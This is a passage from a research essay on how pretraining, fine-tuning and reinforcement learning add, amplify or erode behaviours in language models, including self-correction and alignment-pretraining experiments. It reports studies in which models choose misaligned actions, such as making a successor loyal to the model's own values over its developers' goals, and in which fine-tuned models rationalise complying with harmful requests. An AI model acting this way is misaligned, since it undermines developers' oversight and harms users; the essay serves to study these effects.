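Finally, Ye and colleagues may have configured LoRA poorly in the puzzle experiment. They tried seven ranks and regarded the highest as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning. But doubling the rank from 128 to 256 slightly lowered average accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.8%, so the size of the added matrices probably wasn't what limited LoRA. A more likely reason is that LoRA left the feed-forward layers frozen, whereas full fine-tuning changed them.

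A fairer test would be to pretrain several small models on puzzles with different amounts of correction, then give them all the same LoRA training. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for correction, but there is a similar one that used reinforcement learning and a different skill.

### Amplifying a behavior and adding one

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or strengthens those it already has. The debate centers on how often a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 128. Training that raises the 5% to 90% makes the model's first answer much more likely to be correct but hardly changes its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

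*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved maths and programming problems with solutions their base models could already produce. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training continued. Distillation, which means fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs, could add new patterns of reasoning.

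Amplification may be enough to add a missing disposition. If a base model reconsiders its work in one answer in 200, raising that rate to one in two makes the behavior common without giving the model a new ability. So reinforcement learning could instill many of the behaviors that are rare in text even if it never created an ability.

Reinforcement learning can probably also extend a model's abilities under some conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine functions in ways the base model couldn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can give a model abilities its base model lacks, if the problems come in a suitable order.

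Zhang and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides with puzzles much like those of Ye and colleagues. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of that length but didn't increase the share they could solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, did increase the share, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems far beyond the base model's range worked less well, because a model earns no reward on problems it never solves.

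Their next experiment is close to the fairer test described above. The puzzles came in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. The pretraining text included puzzles of every difficulty in one setting, but only the simplest puzzles, with two operations, in another. The researchers varied how much of the text came from this second setting, then trained every model with the same reinforcement learning on both settings.

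| Share of pretraining text from the second setting | Did reinforcement learning carry the skill over? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| 0.1% | No |
| 1% | Yes, up to 20 operations |

Since only the pretraining text differed, this is good evidence that later training can build on material that makes up a small share of that text, but can do little if the material is absent. The models trained on 10 billion tokens, so the 0.1% share that failed was about 10 million tokens, and the 1% share that worked was about 100 million. In a web corpus of trillions of tokens, even 0.1% would be billions, and nobody knows whether the share or the absolute amount determines success. The missing material was also a setting, so the result may not apply to habits such as admitting mistakes. Fine-tuning on examples might have worked where reinforcement learning failed, because it doesn't depend on the model occasionally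 succeeding by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get around this problem by adding a stage of ordinary next-token training on harder problems before reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, this beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using a little of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the most reliable answers on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, while using a lot worked better on much harder ones.

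### Three tests of a repair

Whether fine-tuning has added a missing behavior depends on the standard used. The model might show the behavior in cases like the training examples, in unfamiliar cases, or after later training for another purpose. Few experiments check all three.

Getting a behavior to appear is the easiest part, and early results can look better or worse than they should. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, a base model began to write "wait" just before its accuracy collapsed, but after eight passes through 20,480 examples, its accuracy was well above where it started. During the collapse, counting words like "wait" would have made the training look too successful, and measuring accuracy would have made it look too unsuccessful. With the same number of training steps, training on 2,500 examples eight times led to a score of 61.7% on a set of competition problems,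 compared with 48.0% for training on 20,000 examples once. Brief experiments may therefore underestimate fine-tuning. In the short pilot, Qwen models recovered from errors less well after training on corrections than after the usual training, but the pilot may have stopped during such a dip in accuracy.

To see whether habits of reasoning carry over to new subjects, the researchers fine-tuned base models on thinking traces from Countdown, the arithmetic game that Gandhi and colleagues used. The traces contain plenty of trial and error but no advanced maths. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on clean solutions to real maths problems.

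| Base model and fine-tuning data | MATH500 | AIME24 | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, none | 77.8% | 14.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, clean maths solutions | 82.4% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 53.0% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, none | 53.7% | 1.7% | 20.9% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, clean maths solutions | 57.9% | 5.0% | 35.7% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, Countdown traces | 54.5% | 2.3% | 25.3% |

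Training on traces from a simple number game nearly tripled Qwen's score on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems, but barely changed InternLM's. InternLM is the larger model, so size alone can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the traces teach a procedure, and that a model needs enough knowledge from pretraining to use it on other problems. This fits the activation account well. However, a larger Qwen model wrote the traces, so they may simply have suited Qwen better.

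Model size still matters within a family. Training on the same long maths traces improved Qwen3-14B on many kinds of task but helped the 1.7-billion-parameter version little or not at all, and the smaller model kept writing very long answers. It seems to have learned to imitate thinking aloud without learning to benefit from it. The puzzle model in the LoRA experiment was even smaller, which may be another reason it failed.

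Learned self-correction can also carry over to new tasks. *Self-Correction Bench* includes a task that requires keeping track of objects as people swap them. When the error was in the model's own answer, the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B chat model corrected it 12.7% of the time, while DeepSeek's distilled version did so 95.0% of the time. However, DeepSeek trained its version on 600,000 reasoning traces, which may have included similar tasks. Narrower training is riskier. After learning to retract answers about famous people's parents, the Llama model rejected right and wrong birthplaces almost equally often.

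### More text about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few experiments to cover all three tests while controlling the pretraining text. They asked whether the way a corpus portrays AI affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. Web text contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and presumably far fewer accounts of AI systems that have the chance to do so but behave well.

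The researchers pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained them on 50 billion tokens. They used the ordinary text for one model. For another, they replaced documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, with other web pages. For the remaining two, they used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents also explained why the system had rejected the alternative.

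The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own values. The researchers counted choices like the second as misaligned. They wrote synthetic documents to match the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles, but none to match the 1,503 that came from textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

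| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked equally well on scenarios that no document had covered. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to those scenarios. As in the work on refusals by Maini and colleagues, a model apparently learns more from seeing a temptation and a reason to resist it than from never seeing the temptation.

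The hypothesis about conditional rates predicts this result, since the new documents changed how often AI systems in the training text behave well when tempted. But the documents mostly describe AI systems from the outside, so the models also had to apply what they read about such systems to themselves. The result is therefore also evidence for the implied-author explanation. In *Training language models on first-person reactions*, models similarly learned a character's attitudes and applied them in situations the text hadn't covered.

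The transfer may be less impressive than it appears from the numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios in the same two-option format, and the aligned options may have had a recognizable style. Choosing the better of two described actions is also easier than behaving well over a long task, which models of this size couldn't have attempted.

All four models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier to target in post-training.

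The safety examples in this post-training were mainly about toxic or dangerous requests. Conversations about deception or power might have closed much of the 25-point gap, but the experiment didn't test this, so the gap doesn't show that post-training is a weak remedy. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between synthetic documents and question-and-answer pairs about compassion for animals. However, the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so even if the documents worked much better, that wouldn't show that their format was the reason.

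#### Adding the documents late

To test when the documents have to appear, the researchers trained more models with the documents added only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end. These models were trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth of the original amount. Adding the documents late changed the base models' choices more than spreading them throughout pretraining. After post-training, the order reversed slightly. The model trained on good examples throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the one trained on them only at the very end, but a two-point difference between single training runs is too small to show which timing works better.

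Developers could therefore add this material to an existing base model without repeating pretraining. Ye and colleagues' full fine-tuning on puzzles supports this, since it also amounted to more pretraining and worked. In both cases, training changed all the model's weights and used a large amount of text, so neither result shows that a few thousand chat examples would be enough.

Adding the documents made the models somewhat less capable. Across seven standard tests, the average score fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were spread throughout pretraining and to 47% when they were added late. Some scores fell further. Spreading the documents throughout lowered a test of physical common sense from 66% to 55%, and adding them late lowered a test of general knowledge from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the decline may be chance. They consider the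 losses small, though they might matter to a developer competing on such tests.

### What later training undoes

After adding a missing behavior, developers usually train the model further for programming, longer reasoning or a particular customer, and the behavior may fade.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models are elastic. When they fine-tuned models that had already learned a behavior in post-training, the models moved quickly back toward their pretrained behavior, then changed more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. They explain this by treating training as data compression. Because the pretraining corpus is so much larger than the post-training data, new training makes the model lose far more of what it learned from the smaller set. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via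 Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they also found that models with more training in good behavior started out better but got worse faster when fine-tuned on bad examples.

Part of that pattern would occur even without any pull from pretraining. If a model gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, one training example pushes it toward that answer about twice as hard as it would if the probability were already 50%. A well-behaved model therefore changes fastest at first and then slows down, wherever it started. Fine-tuning on unrelated material is a better test of elasticity, because the new examples don't oppose the old behavior. In Maini and colleagues' models, refusals faded after training on primary-school maths, but they faded less when the pretraining text had included refusals.

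The effect of the late additions in *Alignment Pretraining* is also hard to explain by the amount of text alone. Half a billion tokens added at the end moved the base model further than ten times as many spread over pretraining, so text seen late in training evidently has more effect per token.

Later training sometimes makes a behavior rarer than it was in the base model. The base models in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* often refused harmful requests briefly and directly. After fine-tuning on long maths traces, they complied much more often, although the traces contained nothing harmful. Typically, a model began with a warning, rationalized the request with a phrase such as "for educational purposes", and then answered. Such rationalizations appeared in 6.3% of the base model's responses and 67.3% of the fine-tuned model's.

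Fine-tuning on the same problems and final solutions, without the thinking, raised the figure only to 31.0% and weakened refusals much less. So the habit of exploring alternatives seems to have caused most of the harm. The researchers suggest that a model trained to keep looking for a way around obstacles may treat its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle. If they are right, strengthening one rare behavior can weaken another, because the persistence that helps a model solve hard problems also makes it less likely to decline when it should.

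This matters for *Alignment Pretraining* because its post-training included no reinforcement learning and no training on long reasoning, both of which are now common. The model still made good choices after some harmless further fine-tuning. But pretraining on text about well-behaved AI didn't protect it from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe examples makes a model behave badly much more widely.

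Follow-up studies have had different results on how long such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several that added synthetic documents between pretraining and post-training. In one, documents about an AI system's guiding principles improved its behavior on unfamiliar tasks, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects mostly disappeared during reasoning training and had no clear benefit in realistic conversations or tasks. In a third, there were benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model was pressured to act against its principles.

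Repeating the examples at a later stage may help, as it did when Li and colleagues put their safety verdicts into both pretraining and fine-tuning.
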